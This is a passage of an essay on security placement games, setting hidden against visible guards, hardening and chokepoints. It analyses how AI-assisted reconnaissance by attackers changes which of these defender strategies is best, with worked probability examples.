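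In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the research organization RAND, Burdette and colleagues (2026) recommend that the US military use AI for deception, among other things. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they imagine software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy's sensors. They argue that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time.

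That argument is weaker against the attackers considered here. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker who needs only one open target doesn't have to reconstruct the whole battlefield. The argument is stronger when he must find nearly everything at once, as in a first strike against hidden missiles.

The chance of detection is the least certain quantity, and it is probably fairly high only as long as AI attack tools remain noisy. *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (2021) found that researchers lacked the data and a general framework to model typical reconnaissance and knew little about how attackers choose between stealthy and noisy methods.

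A defender can measure some of these quantities on her own system. She can run several AI scanners against it without telling her security team, then record how many guards they locate, how many looks her alarms catch, and how long the scanners take to mount an attack after a sighting. The results would set only a lower limit on what a better attacker could do.

### When to spread or harden instead

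If guards can be divided, a defender whose placement is likely to leak may do better to put three tenths of a guard visibly at every target. An attacker would then gain nothing from reconnaissance, so the defender should compare what this thin protection would stop with what hidden guards would stop.

| Attacker's surveillance | Attacks that hidden guards stop |
|---|---|
| No look | 30% |
| One look, redraw before half of strikes | 18% |
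| One look, wrong 20% of the time | 16% |
| One accurate look | 6.7% |
| Two accurate looks | 0.8% |

Spreading defenses evenly is better whenever it stops a larger share of attacks than the figure in the second column, which is only 7% when the attacker gets one accurate look.

*The Price of Covertness* (2026) studies where to put sensors to detect a vehicle that is trying to avoid them. In its detection model, placing all the sensing at one randomly chosen site does at least as well against any given route as spreading it across several sites with the same average at each. The vehicle can't see the draw before choosing its route, and the result can reverse for an attacker who can. Suppose concentrating protection also makes it more effective in the ten-target example, so that three tenths of a guard stops only 9% of attacks. Hidden guards are then far better than an even split against an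 attacker who can't look, but slightly worse against one who gets a single accurate look.

When targets differ in value, a defender may also have to stop randomizing. The police station with two patrols holds the attacker to 2 with its best visible placement and to 1.5 with its best hidden one. But if he can see the random placement, he gains 12 on the quarter of days when a rich district is open and 2 on the others, or 4.5 on average. If he sees the placement with probability s, he expects

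1.5·(1 − s) + 4.5·s = 1.5 + 3·s.

The station should therefore switch to the fixed placement if the attacker sees the patrols on more than one day in six. If it has only one patrol, it should keep randomizing, because the attacker can always gain 12 from a visible placement and randomizing can't leave the station worse off.

Surveillance also affects how a defender should spend new money. Suppose the owner of the ten targets can buy either a fourth guard or better locks that stop 10% of attacks on unguarded targets. Against an attacker who can't look, the guard lowers the attacker's success rate from 70% to 60%, and the locks lower it only to 63%. If the attacker gets one accurate look, the guard lowers it from 93% to 87%, and the locks to 84%. If he sees everything, the guard is useless, but the locks still stop one attack in ten.

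To replace all the protection from secrecy, hardening would have to stop k/n of attacks at every unguarded target. With ten targets, that is 30% for three guards and 90% for nine, so hardening is a more realistic substitute when few targets are guarded. A defender who guards most targets has more to lose from surveillance and more reason to pay for redraws and alarms.

Hardening can also hold up against a large number of AI attackers. In one of Lohn's models, each attack has to get through every layer of defense in a single attempt. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. Against a million times as many attacks, the defender could keep that chance the same with only 27 such layers, or with ten layers that each fail about 11% of the time. This holds even if the attackers know where every layer is, but it requires the layers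 to fail independently. If one flaw opened several of them, an attacker who found it would have far fewer than ten layers to get through.

In some networks, the best placement is the same whatever the attacker knows. Kouam and Rass found this for the MiR100, an industrial robot whose attack routes mostly pass through a few points. With five of those points protected, the attacker succeeded only 2.5% of the time, whether or not he saw the defenses. On a test web application with four largely separate ways in, however, the best placements depended on what he knew.

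A defender with such chokepoints can guard them openly, provided her map of the routes is complete. Kouam and Rass built their map of the web application with an AI agent and note that different agents produce different maps. A more capable attacker might find a route around a point that the defender thought was unavoidable.
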